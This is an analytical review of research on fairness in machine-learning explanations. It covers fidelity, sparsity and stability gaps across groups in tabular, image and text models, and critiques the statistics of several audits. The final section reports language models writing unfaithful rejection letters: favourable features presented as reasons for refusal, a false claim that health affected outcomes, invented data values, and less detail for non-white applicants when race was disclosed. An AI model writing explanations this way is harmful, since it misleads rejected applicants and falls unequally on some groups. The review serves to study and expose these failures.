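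For SHAP with $n$ features and straight-line distance, explanations then almost always change by at most $2\sqrt{n}\,L$ times the distance. This is because a SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two model outputs, one with the feature and one without. A small change in the person's features moves each output by at most $L$ times the distance, so the score moves by at most twice that. Combining the $n$ scores gives the factor $\sqrt{n}$. Khan and colleagues prove similar results for methods that remove one feature at a time. In their experiments, making neural networks smoother also made the explanations more stable.

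The result guarantees stable explanations for smooth models, but it doesn't prove that explanations of a less smooth model must be unstable. It also requires the model to be smooth on artificial inputs with some features removed, which may not resemble anyone in the data. Still, some models have correct explanations that have to be unstable for one group. Suppose that in a bank's model, a man's chance of repaying falls steadily from 0.70 with no debt to 0.30 with a debt of 10,000. A woman's chance stays at 0.70 up to a debt of 5,000 and then drops at once to 0.30. If nothing else affects the output, debt's SHAP score differs by 0.40 between a woman who owes 4,900 and one who owes 5,100, but by only 0.008 between two men who owe those amounts.

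An explanation method that was equally stable for men and women here would misdescribe the model. The instability can help the bank find a sudden drop that it may want to remove. Dai and colleagues therefore treat unequal stability as a possible warning sign about the model. They also cite earlier work that found unstable explanations of stable models, where the fault lies with the explanation method.

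Models are often less robust for some groups. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, estimated how much an image must change before a neural network's prediction changes, using two datasets of face photos and two of photos of everyday objects. In almost all cases, some groups or classes were closer to the decision boundary than others. In one example, a small alteration changed the predicted age group for a photo of a Black woman, but an alteration of the same size didn't change the prediction for a photo of a white man.

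A model can be less robust for one group than for another even when it is equally accurate for both. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that make no mistakes on the same data. With the first, a small change to the input could change the prediction for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. With the second, the figure is 30% for both groups.

A person close to the decision boundary can still have stable explanations. If the model is equally smooth around a woman with a predicted chance of 0.51 and a man with 0.80, their SHAP scores will be equally stable, even though a small change could reverse her decision and not his. Nanda and colleagues' finding matters more for explanations of the decision itself, which have to change when the decision changes.

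Simplifying explanations can also make them unstable. Suppose debt scores −0.20 and income −0.19 for one applicant, and the reverse for an almost identical applicant. Their full explanations are nearly the same, but an explanation limited to the most important feature switches from debt to income. If such near-ties are more common among women, limiting the length of explanations will create a gap in stability between women and men, even if the model is equally smooth for both.

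Equally stable explanations across groups do not show that the model reasons about each group in the same way. *MESD* (2026), which measures gaps in stability across combinations of attributes such as race and sex, cautions that a model with stable explanations may still reason inconsistently.

### Conflicts that no explanation method can avoid

Some of these conflicts disappear with a better explanation method, and others remain as long as the bank keeps the same black box.

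| Goals | Can a better method always reconcile them? | Source of the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High fidelity and equal fidelity | Yes | The surrogate is too simple to fit every group |
| High fidelity and simplicity | No | The model depends on more features than the explanation may use |
| High fidelity and equal simplicity | No | The model depends on more features for one group |
| High fidelity and equal stability | No | The model's output changes more abruptly for one group |
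| Equal fidelity and simplicity | Yes | Short explanations make mistakes, which may fall mostly on one group |

Simplicity and equal fidelity (the last row) are always compatible, because an explanation that flips a coin is simple and equally faithful to all groups. But if the bank also wants high fidelity, it may be unable to have all three. In the example with the three conditions, no explanation with fewer than three features can exceed 75% fidelity for the younger applicants.

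Popoola and Sheppard go further in their survey and describe fairness, accuracy and explainability as a trilemma with deep structural causes. But the trilemma does not arise in every case. If a short, smooth formula predicts as well as any other model and uses the same features for everybody, the bank can use that formula as its model without sacrificing any of the three. How often such a formula exists depends on the data.

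A bank that can retrain its black box can also try to remove the cause of a conflict. *MESD* adds the stability gap to the training objectives, alongside predictive performance and the fairness of the decisions. In 12 of 15 evaluations, no competitor beat its models on all three objectives together. This suggests that the models are good compromises, but they may still have given up some performance to reduce the gap.

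Making decisions fairer may reduce robustness. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) analyses a simplified setting in which one group's data vary more than the other's. It proves that a fairness constraint in this setting moves the decision boundary closer to people on average. Small changes in their data can then reverse more decisions. A bank that retrains its model for fairness should therefore remeasure how stable its explanations are.

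If the bank can't change the black box, it can set a minimum fidelity for each group or limit the fidelity gap without ever having to give a false explanation, but requiring equal sparsity or equal stability sometimes forces it to give one. The bank should measure sparsity and stability for each group, but if either differs between groups, it should examine the model before deciding whether anything needs correcting.

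## What audits of models on tabular data have found

The two audits from 2022 are still the main evidence that explanation quality differs between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues compared fidelity across groups on four datasets, and Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on three datasets. Their results include one large gap that chance can't explain, in which men get the worse explanations. A few other gaps depend heavily on the researchers' training or scoring choices, and many are too small to tell from noise.

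### Fidelity gaps on four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets that are common in research on fairness.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | People | Groups compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Income over $50,000 | 48,842 | Two sexes |
| LSAC | Law student passes the bar exam | 20,427 | Five races |
| MIMIC | Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | Two sexes |
| Recidivism | Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | Two races |

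For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on half of the people. They used another 40% to fit and tune the explanations and the last 10% to measure fidelity. No model saw which group a person belonged to. They explained each black box with LIME, SHAP, a generalised additive model (GAM) and a shallow decision tree. SHAP had no gaps at all, which follows from how they scored it. For the neural networks, the other methods had these gaps, in percentage points:

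| Dataset | Method | Gap from average, accuracy | Mean pairwise gap, accuracy | Mean pairwise gap, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | LIME | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult | GAM | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Adult | Tree | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| LSAC | LIME | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| LSAC | GAM | 13.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| LSAC | Tree | 11.5 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| MIMIC | LIME | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| MIMIC | GAM | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
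| MIMIC | Tree | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Recidivism | LIME | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Recidivism | GAM | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism | Tree | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The gaps in accuracy were much smaller when the black box was a logistic regression, at most 4.5 points between groups and 3.7 points from the average. LIME's smallest gap from the average, 0.1 points, was for the logistic regression on the recidivism data.

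In their introduction, Balagopalan and colleagues summarise these results as gaps of up to 7% between groups and up to 21% below the average. The 21% is the gap from average in accuracy for LIME on the LSAC network. They don't name the measure behind the 7%, but it may be the AUROC gap of 6.6 points for the same LIME explanations. The largest gaps between groups were 20.6 points in accuracy, between men and women in Adult, and 8.1 points in AUROC, for the decision tree that imitated the logistic regression on MIMIC. Quoting only the 7% understates the accuracy gap in Adult by about two thirds.

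Explanations with a small gap across groups could still be poor. The tree that imitated the MIMIC network had an accuracy gap of only 2 points, but its overall fidelity was the lowest in the study, an AUROC of 73.4%.

### Which of the gaps are real

Balagopalan and colleagues report that the gaps are statistically significant, but their test would almost always produce that result. They ran each experiment five times and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the five gaps tend to lie above zero. If all five do, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. But the gaps are absolute differences, which are never negative, so the test would normally find a significant gap even between two groups with exactly the same true fidelity.

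The five runs also seem to share one test set. The recidivism test set has about 615 defendants, so the logistic regression's accuracy of 68.5% would normally vary by almost 2 points between random samples of that size, but the reported variation is 0.0. The runs therefore probably differ only in the software's random choices, and the small ± figures in the paper are weak evidence of how much the results would vary with new people.

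A rough estimate of how much groups would differ by chance is more useful than the reported significance. If fidelity on the recidivism data were 99% for everyone, measured fidelity would still differ between two groups of defendants by about 0.7 points on average. Gaps of 0.1 to 0.6 points there could easily be chance, as could the gaps of about 1 point in MIMIC. Gaps of 2 points or more on these datasets may be real, but being confident would require data on more people.

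The strongest single result in either audit is on the Adult dataset, where LIME's gap is 20.6 points. The test set has almost 4,900 people, so the margin of error on the gap is under 3 points.

The LSAC gaps are large but unstable. About 95% of the students passed the bar exam, and a network trained on such data predicts failure for less than 1% of people. To avoid this, Balagopalan and colleagues repeated the failing students in the training data until they made up half of it. When they skipped this step, LIME's mean pairwise accuracy gap for the network fell from 12.2 to 2.9 points, and the tree's fell from 7.4 to 3.9, but the tree's AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 21.7 points. In a test set of about 2,000 students, a network trained without the repetition predicts failure for at most 20 people across five racial groups, so a group's AUROC can depend on one or two of them. Accuracy estimates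 are also imprecise for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the students has about 100 people in the test set, which gives a margin of error of 8 or 9 points if fidelity is around 75%.

The 21.4-point figure shows that one racial group got much worse LIME explanations of one network. It is poor evidence of what would happen with another model trained on the same students' data.

### The worse-served groups

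When there are two groups, the gap from average divided by the gap between the groups equals $1-p$, where $p$ is the worse-served group's share of all people. For LIME and the neural network on Adult,

$$1 - p = \frac{6.9}{20.6} \approx 0.33, \qquad p \approx 0.67$$

In Adult, fidelity was lower for men than for women with all three methods and both black boxes. About two thirds of the people in the dataset are men, so average fidelity is closer to the men's figure, and the men's gap from average should be about a third of the gap between men and women. The reported gaps have about that ratio in every case. For LIME explaining the network, the gap from average is 6.9 points, and it would have been nearly 14 if women had had the lower fidelity. The gap between men and women is 20.6 points, and fidelity for women can't exceed 100%, so LIME can't have agreed with the network about more than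 79.4% of the men.

LIME matched the network less often for men than for women, probably in part because the network's predictions for women are easier to match. Judging from the published rates, the network predicts a high income for roughly 25% of men and 9% of women. A surrogate that predicted a low income for everybody would therefore agree with it for about 75% of men and 91% of women, a gap of 16 points. The difference in rates can't produce a larger gap on its own. LIME's gap was larger, so LIME must also have been worse at matching the same kind of prediction for men than for women.

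Balagopalan and colleagues remark that the group with the lowest fidelity, which they call "disadvantaged", is not always the minority, whereas Popoola and Sheppard's survey repeats the usual assumption that minorities get the worse explanations. For the GAMs and trees, Balagopalan and colleagues list the worst-served group in each of the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and method. It was the largest group seven times, the smallest six times and one in between three times. They say that the worst-served groups are generally not the majority, which is true in nine of the 16 combinations. But picking a group at random each time would also give about nine, because LSAC has four groups that are not the majority and only one that is.

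The minority group in a dataset is also not always the group disadvantaged in society. Black defendants make up about 60% of the recidivism data, yet they had the worst explanations in three of the four combinations there. Those gaps are small, but a reader who looked only at minority groups would miss them. In MIMIC, the sex with fewer patients always had the worse explanations, by 1 or 2 points.

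These findings don't show that minorities are safe from worse explanations, since a surrogate that can match only one of two groups' cut-offs will still tend to match the larger group's. But an auditor who checks only whether women's explanations are below average would have passed LIME on Adult, even though about a fifth or more of the men got an explanation that disagreed with the model's prediction.

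### Gaps in six methods and five measures

Dai and colleagues compared the sexes in German Credit and Student Performance, and racial groups in COMPAS, which comes from the same source as the recidivism data. They also used a logistic regression and a neural network, this time with three layers. Besides LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, they tested plain ("vanilla") gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and MAPLE (which, like LIME, fits a local linear model).

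One audit measured explanation quality by overlap with the model's true weights (for logistic regression only), prediction gap, sparsity, instability and inconsistency. It reported significant differences at the 0.05 level in 30 of 162 comparisons between two groups (18.5%).

| | Overlap | Prediction gap | Sparsity | Instability | Inconsistency | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
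| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 of 27 (33.3%) |
| SHAP | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |
| Vanilla gradients | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 of 27 (22.2%) |
| LIME | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 27 (11.1%) |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 27 (11.1%) |
| MAPLE | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 27 (3.7%) |
| All, logistic regression | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 15 of 90 (16.7%) |
| All, neural network | – | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 15 of 72 (20.8%) |

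Their list of p-values contains a 31st below 0.05, for the sparsity of SHAP explanations of the logistic regression on Student Performance (p = 0.016). If it counts, SHAP ties with Integrated Gradients.

Dai and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and SHAP are more prone to gaps than the other methods. But more than half of the significant gaps for Integrated Gradients are in sparsity, and they don't consider unequal sparsity a problem in itself. The overlap measure can also penalise both methods for giving correct explanations to people close to the average. Without the sparsity and overlap measures, vanilla gradients have five significant gaps, SHAP has four and Integrated Gradients has three. On the prediction gap, the only measure of faithfulness they applied to both kinds of model, every method has between one and three significant results out of six, which is too close to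 rank them.

They also conclude that gaps are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear, but the counts barely support this. Excluding the overlap measure, which doesn't apply to neural networks, 15 of 72 results were significant for neural networks and 13 of 72 for logistic regressions. They state that 80% of the stability gaps came from neural networks, but by their p-values it was three out of five. The prediction gap supports the conclusion somewhat better, with seven significant results for neural networks and four for logistic regressions. Their charts also show larger differences between the groups' averages for neural networks, although those results vary more from run to run.

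Significant gaps were most common in German Credit and COMPAS, with 12 each, compared with six in Student Performance. Twenty combinations of method, model and dataset had at least one significant gap, and ten of those had only one. Dai and colleagues sensibly advise against using one measure as a substitute for the others.

None of the 30 significant results would survive a correction for the number of tests, so only their total is informative. That total is well above the number of false positives expected by chance. A 5% level suggests about eight in 162 comparisons, but with so few runs the possible p-values jump from 0.032 to 0.056, so the expected number is closer to five.

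The table also contains fewer than 30 separate findings, because some explanation methods give the same results. For a logistic regression, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad rank the features in the same order, so they leave the same features outside the top five. Their p-values for the prediction gap are identical on COMPAS (0.151), Student Performance (0.690) and German Credit (0.032), so the table counts the significant gap on German Credit twice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often agree as well.

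The overlap between the five splits matters most for a small dataset such as German Credit, which has 1,000 people. If the women in it happen to have unusual finances, so will the women in every split. For several methods, explanation quality probably differed between the groups in these samples, but the p-values don't show by how much or which group got worse explanations.

### Why SHAP looks perfect in one audit and poor in the other

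SHAP had 100% fidelity for every group in the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, but the second-highest number of significant gaps between groups in the audit by Dai and colleagues. The audits tested different things, so these results don't contradict each other.

Balagopalan and colleagues evaluated LIME and SHAP only on the person whose prediction they were explaining. For SHAP, that means adding the feature scores to the average prediction and comparing the total with the black box's output. With all features included, the two match by construction, so SHAP always gets a perfect result. The loan applicant's scores of −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt take the average prediction of 0.70 down to the black box's output of 0.30. If a faulty program swapped the two scores, the total would still be 0.30, and this test would not detect the error.

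Integrated Gradients would pass for the same reason, since its scores add up to the difference from the baseline. LIME has no such guarantee, but its fidelity also rose to almost 100% when Balagopalan and colleagues made it draw its altered copies from a very wide area. Few people would call the result a better explanation, because distant copies count for little in the regression and the surrogate mostly has to match the person's own prediction.

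Dai and colleagues test whether SHAP puts the right features in its top five, whether its scores change when the input changes slightly, and how many features get a non-negligible score. They don't check whether the scores sum to the model's output minus the baseline. A SHAP explanation can meet that condition exactly and still do badly on all three tests.

Neither result shows whether SHAP serves groups equally well. The zero gaps are no evidence that it does, and Balagopalan and colleagues themselves found gaps once SHAP used fewer features, as most explanations for people do. The 29.6% is weak evidence of unequal quality, since half of those results concern sparsity or the overlap with the weights. A bank that shows applicants their top few SHAP features should test those features, for instance by measuring the prediction gap against random explanations for each group.

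### Audits of image models

Direct replications of the two audits are hard to find. Later work on tabular data, such as the simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, has mostly looked for the causes of unequal explanation quality. Most of the newer audits concern images, where an explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction.

Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, studied explanations of software that detects when somebody holds up a photo, video or mask to fool a face recognition system. They trained one model on both sexes, one on men only and one on women only, and tested them on 53,827 images of men and 19,042 of women. They mapped which pixels mattered to each decision using Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients in the network's last image-processing layer, and its variant Grad-CAM++. To score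 a map, they deleted the 5% to 30% of pixels it marked as most important, or inserted only those pixels into a black image, and recorded the model's error rate. With a good map, errors rise quickly as pixels are deleted and fall quickly as they are inserted.

The area under these curves differed between the sexes by 0.005 to 0.015, or roughly 2 to 6 percentage points of error on average over the range tested. Huber and colleagues call this a clear sign of gender bias, but they report no significance test or confidence interval. For the model trained on both sexes, the maps score better for women on deletion (0.109 against 0.104 with Grad-CAM) and better for men on insertion (0.052 against 0.059, where lower is better), so it is hard to say which sex gets the better maps.

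They also found that the deletion test favoured whichever sex the model was trained on, and took this to mean that the explanations share the model's bias. But in their results, each model made more mistakes about the sex it was trained on, which is evidence against that interpretation. The model trained on women had an error rate of 5.90% for women and 2.96% for men, and the one trained on men had 13.13% for men and 10.62% for women.

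Other researchers have compared what saliency maps look like across groups instead of how good they are. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, used about 90,000 retinal photographs to train and test a model that detects diabetic eye disease. It caught 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin and 54% among white patients. They averaged the saliency maps within each of five ethnic groups and scored how similar the averages were, with 1 meaning identical. The scores ran from 0.89 to 0.92 for one explanation method and from 0.85 to 0.88 for another.

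This is closer to a test of equal content than of equal quality. Two groups can have similar average maps even if one group's maps miss the diseased spots more often. Averaging also conceals variation between individual maps, which had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 to their own group's average with the first method. Djoumessi and Berens used only cases that the model got right, which excluded the 46% of diseased white patients whom the model missed. The lowest score, 0.79 for Asian patients with the mildest form of the disease, may be noise from averaging too few maps. The whole dataset has 321 such images, so the test set has about 50.

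Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, audited the explanations of pneumonia-detection models for differences between the sexes. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, objects that such comparisons on medical images had no outlines of the disease for checking the saliency maps, so a difference between maps does not necessarily mean a difference in quality.

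Jaheen's own audit covers 1,345 mammograms with cancer, on which radiologists had outlined the lesions, and compares dense with non-dense breasts. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, so these patients may need good explanations most, although density is not a protected attribute. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 9 to 19 points. Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blurs one patch at a time and records how the prediction changes, had gaps of 10 and 13 points.

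Much of the gap between dense and other breasts came from differences between the cancers. Calcifications, tiny specks of calcium that all the methods located poorly, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in other breasts. After Jaheen adjusted for lesion type, size and several other factors, about half of the gap in hits remained for Grad-CAM and occlusion, but neither remaining gap was significant after correction for multiple tests. A second measure compared the concentration of the map inside the lesion with that in the rest of the breast. On this measure, the adjusted gaps for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients were small enough for Jaheen to rule out a large difference. Occlusion still had a significant gap, with a concentration 32% lower in dense breasts, but this gap came mainly from one of the three network designs and shrank when the adjustment could differ between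 methods.

The unadjusted gap is the right one for judging what patients receive, because a patient with dense breasts gets a map that correctly shows the cancer's location 44% of the time, whatever the reason. The adjusted gap is better for judging whether the explanation method is at fault.

A map that misses the lesion can still be faithful if the model based its prediction on some other part of the breast. Jaheen found that the models did rely less on the lesion in dense breasts. A separate test of faithfulness, which compares the effects of removing the most and least important pixels, showed no significant adjusted gap between the groups. The maps may therefore be about equally faithful for both groups but less useful to a doctor who examines dense breasts. The real difference could be larger than the audit suggests, because the dataset included only cancers that a radiologist had been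 able to see.

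## What audits of language models and of explanations they write have found

Audits of text models find gender gaps in explanation quality far more often than audits of tabular models do. In the largest audit, by Dhaini and colleagues, 72.4% of comparisons between women and men showed a significant gap. But more than half of the comparisons come from a task in which the model predicts gender, and the gaps there may come from the models rather than the explanation methods. Newer audits examine explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. Weaker models misstated the facts more often for some groups, and one strong model gave rejected non-white applicants less detail when the prompt disclosed their race.

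### Word scores for text classifiers

Dhaini and colleagues tested TinyBERT, BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, which Meta trained on text with fewer gendered words. These models are small and old, with 14 to 355 million parameters. The six explanation methods were LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the two gradient methods that multiply each score by the input. They scored each explanation on seven measures: comprehensiveness and sufficiency in standard and soft versions, the Gini index, sparsity and sensitivity.

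Gender matters to the task to a different degree in each of the four datasets. Two are versions of GECO, a collection of sentence pairs such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". The model classifies the gender of the sentence or of its subject. The third, Stereotypes, contains 1,675 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model determines whether a sentence expresses a stereotype that people hold about that gender. The fourth is COMPAS, with each defendant's record written as a line of text.

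The researchers trained each model five times on each dataset, which makes 4,200 comparisons. They added 840 by training BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone. Of all 5,040 comparisons, 54.8% had both a significant gap and a Cohen's $d$ of at least 0.2, which is conventionally a small effect. The counts in their result tables give 69.7% significant gaps, slightly below the 72.4% in their text, and break down like this:

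| Share of comparisons with a significant gap | GECO | GECO, from scratch | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 87% | 90% | 71% | 63% |
| Soft versions of both | 98% | 93% | 17% | 40% |
| Gini index | 70% | 83% | 68% | 65% |
| Sparsity | 49% | 76% | 40% | 57% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| All measures | 83% | 83% | 48% | 55% |

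Chance can't explain these numbers. Each test compares hundreds of individual texts, and only about 5% of tests would be significant if there were no differences.

Integrated Gradients had the fewest gaps in this audit but the most in the tabular audit by Dai and colleagues. Gaps of at least a small size occurred in 49% of comparisons for Integrated Gradients, 51% for each of the plain gradient methods, 57% for LIME, 59% for SHAP and 60% for Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input. Because the rankings differ, a bank can't use either one to choose a method for its own model.

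### Whether the explanation methods are at fault

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the gaps come mainly from the explanation methods, because the gaps persist when a model is trained only on GECO, which treats the genders identically. The weakness of this argument is that gender is the label in GECO and the models classify nearly all the sentences correctly, so comparing women's sentences with men's is almost the same as comparing the two predicted classes.

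A model can treat two classes differently even if the data are perfectly balanced. Suppose it answers "male" if it finds words such as "he" and "his", and "female" otherwise. Deleting "he" from a sentence about a man reverses the prediction, so a good explanation gets a high score for comprehensiveness. Deleting "she" or any other word from a sentence about a woman changes nothing, so even the best possible explanation would score about zero. The model would still be equally accurate for both genders, so the researchers' check on accuracy can't rule this out. A model could also learn the opposite rule, with "male" as the default.

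If this is what happens, retraining the same model should sometimes reverse the gap, and in at least some cases it does. For GPT-2 explained with plain gradients on the first version of GECO, all five runs had a significant gap in sensitivity, but the average effect size was only about 0.04, with a standard deviation of 1.28. Some runs must therefore have favoured women and others men, although the explanation method was the same each time. Dhaini and colleagues also find that a given model's faithfulness gaps often favour the same group whichever explanation method is used. They infer that the direction of the gap depends more on the model than on the method, which is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion.

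The explanation method does affect whether some gaps appear. For RoBERTa on GECO, LIME and SHAP showed significant gaps in 39 of 40 comparisons on the two simplicity measures, while the four gradient methods showed them in 8 of 80. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the method. But a gap in simplicity may be as harmless here as in tabular models.

The from-scratch runs show that gaps can appear even when a model has not been pretrained on biased text. Pretraining still affects which gaps appear. Without it, sensitivity gaps for BERT and GPT-2 on GECO fell from 93% of comparisons to 55%, and sparsity gaps rose from 45% to 76%.

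Gender isn't the label in the Stereotypes dataset, but exactly one sentence in each pair counts as a real stereotype, so changing the gender always changes the correct answer. If half of the stereotypes were about women and half about men, gender and the label would be unrelated overall. Dhaini and colleagues don't report the proportions, and the stereotypes they print as examples are all about women. If most of the dataset is like that, a model could get most answers right by relying on the word "she". TinyBERT, the smallest model, classified every test sentence correctly, which is compatible with such a shortcut.

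The measures also disagree on this dataset. Standard comprehensiveness and sufficiency show gaps in 71% of comparisons, but the soft versions show gaps in only 17%. The researchers suggest that soft removal of words can help reduce disparities, but the explanations were the same in both cases and only the measurement changed.

COMPAS is closer to a real use, and gender is only one item in each record. Women and men in the data also differ in their previous offences and in how often they reoffend. Any of these differences could change the scores without the explanations being worse for either sex. RoBERTa showed the fewest gaps, in 29% of comparisons against 48% to 69% for the other models, and the researchers suggest that larger models might help. But RoBERTa made the same prediction for every defendant in all five runs, so it had learned nothing useful, and its result is poor evidence that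 size helps.

A cleaner experiment would use pairs with the same correct answer, such as "She loved the film" and "He loved the film" in a task of judging whether a review is positive. The researchers could then compare scores within each pair, and score random explanations for each gender as a baseline. Until then, the 72.4% is evidence that scores often differ between women's and men's texts, but not an estimate of how often women or men get worse explanations.

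### Narratives for rejected applicants

An applicant who receives a SHAP score of −0.25 for debt may not know what to do with it. Some organisations therefore have a language model turn the scores into a short letter, but this step can also make explanations unequal. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) audited only this step.

The researchers trained a model on each of four datasets, leaving out the protected attributes, and picked 100 people per dataset who got an unfavourable prediction. The decisions were refusals of credit, promotion or law school admission, and compulsory remedial classes for students. All but the credit refusals were hypothetical. Five language models then received each person's data and top three SHAP features, and wrote a letter of up to 250 words. Another language model extracted the claims from each letter so that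 the researchers could compare them with the SHAP output. In a manual check of 100 letters, 94 had no extraction errors.

They wrote each person's letter under three conditions. The prompt either disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or disclosed them with one changed to a false value, for instance describing a woman as a man. This allows five comparisons, shown here for sex:

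| Comparison | Letters compared | What a difference means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Women and men, sex disclosed | There is a gap, whatever its cause |
| Indirect | Women and men, sex withheld | Other features cause a gap |
| Disclosure | The same women, sex disclosed and withheld | Disclosing the attributes changes the letter |
| Direct | The same women, described as women and as men | The stated sex changes the letter |
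| Value | Women described as men, and actual men | Other features cause a gap even when the stated sex is the same |

A letter is faithful here if it matches the SHAP output on the values of the person's features, their order of importance, and the direction of each feature's influence. A faithful letter could still misdescribe the model if the SHAP explanation was wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6% of the top features, GPT-4.1 for 94.4%, Mistral Large for 89.7%, Ministral 14B for 76.2% and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%. In most of the mistakes, the models presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant faithfulness gaps, none of them in the letters by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

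They also found 34 gaps in the features the letters mentioned and 6 in tone. Some of the 59 findings are less reliable than others. The researchers corrected for multiple testing only within small batches, and there could be up to 880 batches by a rough count. Even if no letters really differed, as many as 44 batches could then produce a false finding, though the true number is probably much lower because many of the measures hardly varied. The researchers couldn't identify a cause for 6 of the 19 faithfulness gaps, and chance is a reasonable guess for those. The findings below are more convincing because the problems can be seen in the letters.

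### How an error that ignores sex can harm women more

The Saudi HR dataset covers private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia, and the model predicts which of them will leave. Having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o mini wrote that it raised the risk, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That reasoning is sensible for employees in general but wrong about this model.

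The mistake affected women more because more of them had one to five years of experience. A calculation shows how much of the gap this can explain, if experience was the top feature for all of these employees and the error rate of 95% was the same for both sexes:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have 1 to 5 years of experience | 53% | 26% |
| Get the wrong direction for that reason | 50% | 25% |
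| Would get the right direction if there were no other errors | 50% | 75% |
| Got the right direction for their top feature in the study | 37% | 70% |

This one error would account for about three quarters of the gap. The rest could come from other features or from chance.

Van den Bulck and colleagues describe a check of this explanation for age, where the pattern was similar. The direction was right for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and for 67% of older ones. When the prompt described the younger employees as older, the figure only changed from 34% to 32%, so the stated age wasn't the cause of the gap.

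A man and a woman who each have three years of experience get the same false letter. The letters could therefore meet Popoola and Sheppard's demand for equal content and still be much less faithful for women on average. An auditor who only swaps the sex in each prompt and looks for changes would miss this problem.

Some letters contained false reasons because none of the top features supported the decision. In the student dataset, a predicted 10% chance of failing was enough to send someone to remedial classes. For a third of the students selected, all three top features pointed towards passing, and Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented some of these strengths as risks. This happened more to students in poor health, who more often had three top features pointing towards passing (44% against 25%). When health was left out of the prompt, Mistral Large got the direction right for 83% of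 features for students in poor health and 92% for the others. The low threshold makes such cases unusually common here, but any bank with a cautious cut-off could have some.

### Disclosing or withholding protected attributes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no faithfulness gaps, but it accounts for half of the 34 gaps in what the letters mentioned. The clearest gaps involve race in the law school data. When the prompt disclosed race and sex, the model added a statement that they had played no part in the decision for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the prompt described the non-white applicants as white, the rate for them fell to 10%, so the stated race caused the difference.

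Non-white applicants also got less detail when their race and sex were disclosed. Besides the top three features, each applicant had three others that the letter could mention. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 28.0% of these on average when race and sex were withheld and 14.7% when both were disclosed, a drop from 0.84 to 0.44 extra features per letter.

Van den Bulck and colleagues attribute the fall to the disclaimers, which use up part of the 250 words, but this probably explains only part of it. Letters with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the extra features, 12.9 points less than the 23.6% in letters without one. Disclosure raised the share of non-white applicants who got a disclaimer from 8% to 38%. That 30-point rise would lower the average share of extra features mentioned by about 4 points, but the average fell by more than 13.

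When the attributes were disclosed, white applicants' letters mentioned about 26% of the extra features, based on the published averages, compared with 14.7% for non-white applicants. This difference isn't among the study's significant findings. The evidence is therefore stronger that disclosure reduced the detail non-white applicants received than that they received less detail than white applicants.

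Disclosing students' health to GPT-4o mini led it to make false claims. It mentioned health in 28% of letters to students in poor health and 2% of letters to the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although it had been told that the prediction model hadn't used health. When the prompt described the healthier students as being in bad health, the share of their letters that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

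The differences in tone were small. GPT-4.1's letters to boys were less positive than its letters to girls, scoring 0.37 against 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a letter with 20 emotionally loaded words, replacing one positive word with a negative one would change the score by 0.10. Few students would be likely to notice a gap of 0.07.

Withholding the attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone, but made GPT-4o mini's explanations less faithful. The model sometimes replaced an employee's data with the value most common among employees who weren't refused, then based its explanation of the refusal on that value. It wrote that people who had received outside job offers "have had limited external offers". This happened in 20 of 38 cases with the attributes withheld and 6 of 38 with them disclosed. For women, the model stated 95.6% of values correctly with disclosure and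 84.2% without. The researchers don't know why, as the model shouldn't need to know a person's sex or age to copy a number correctly.

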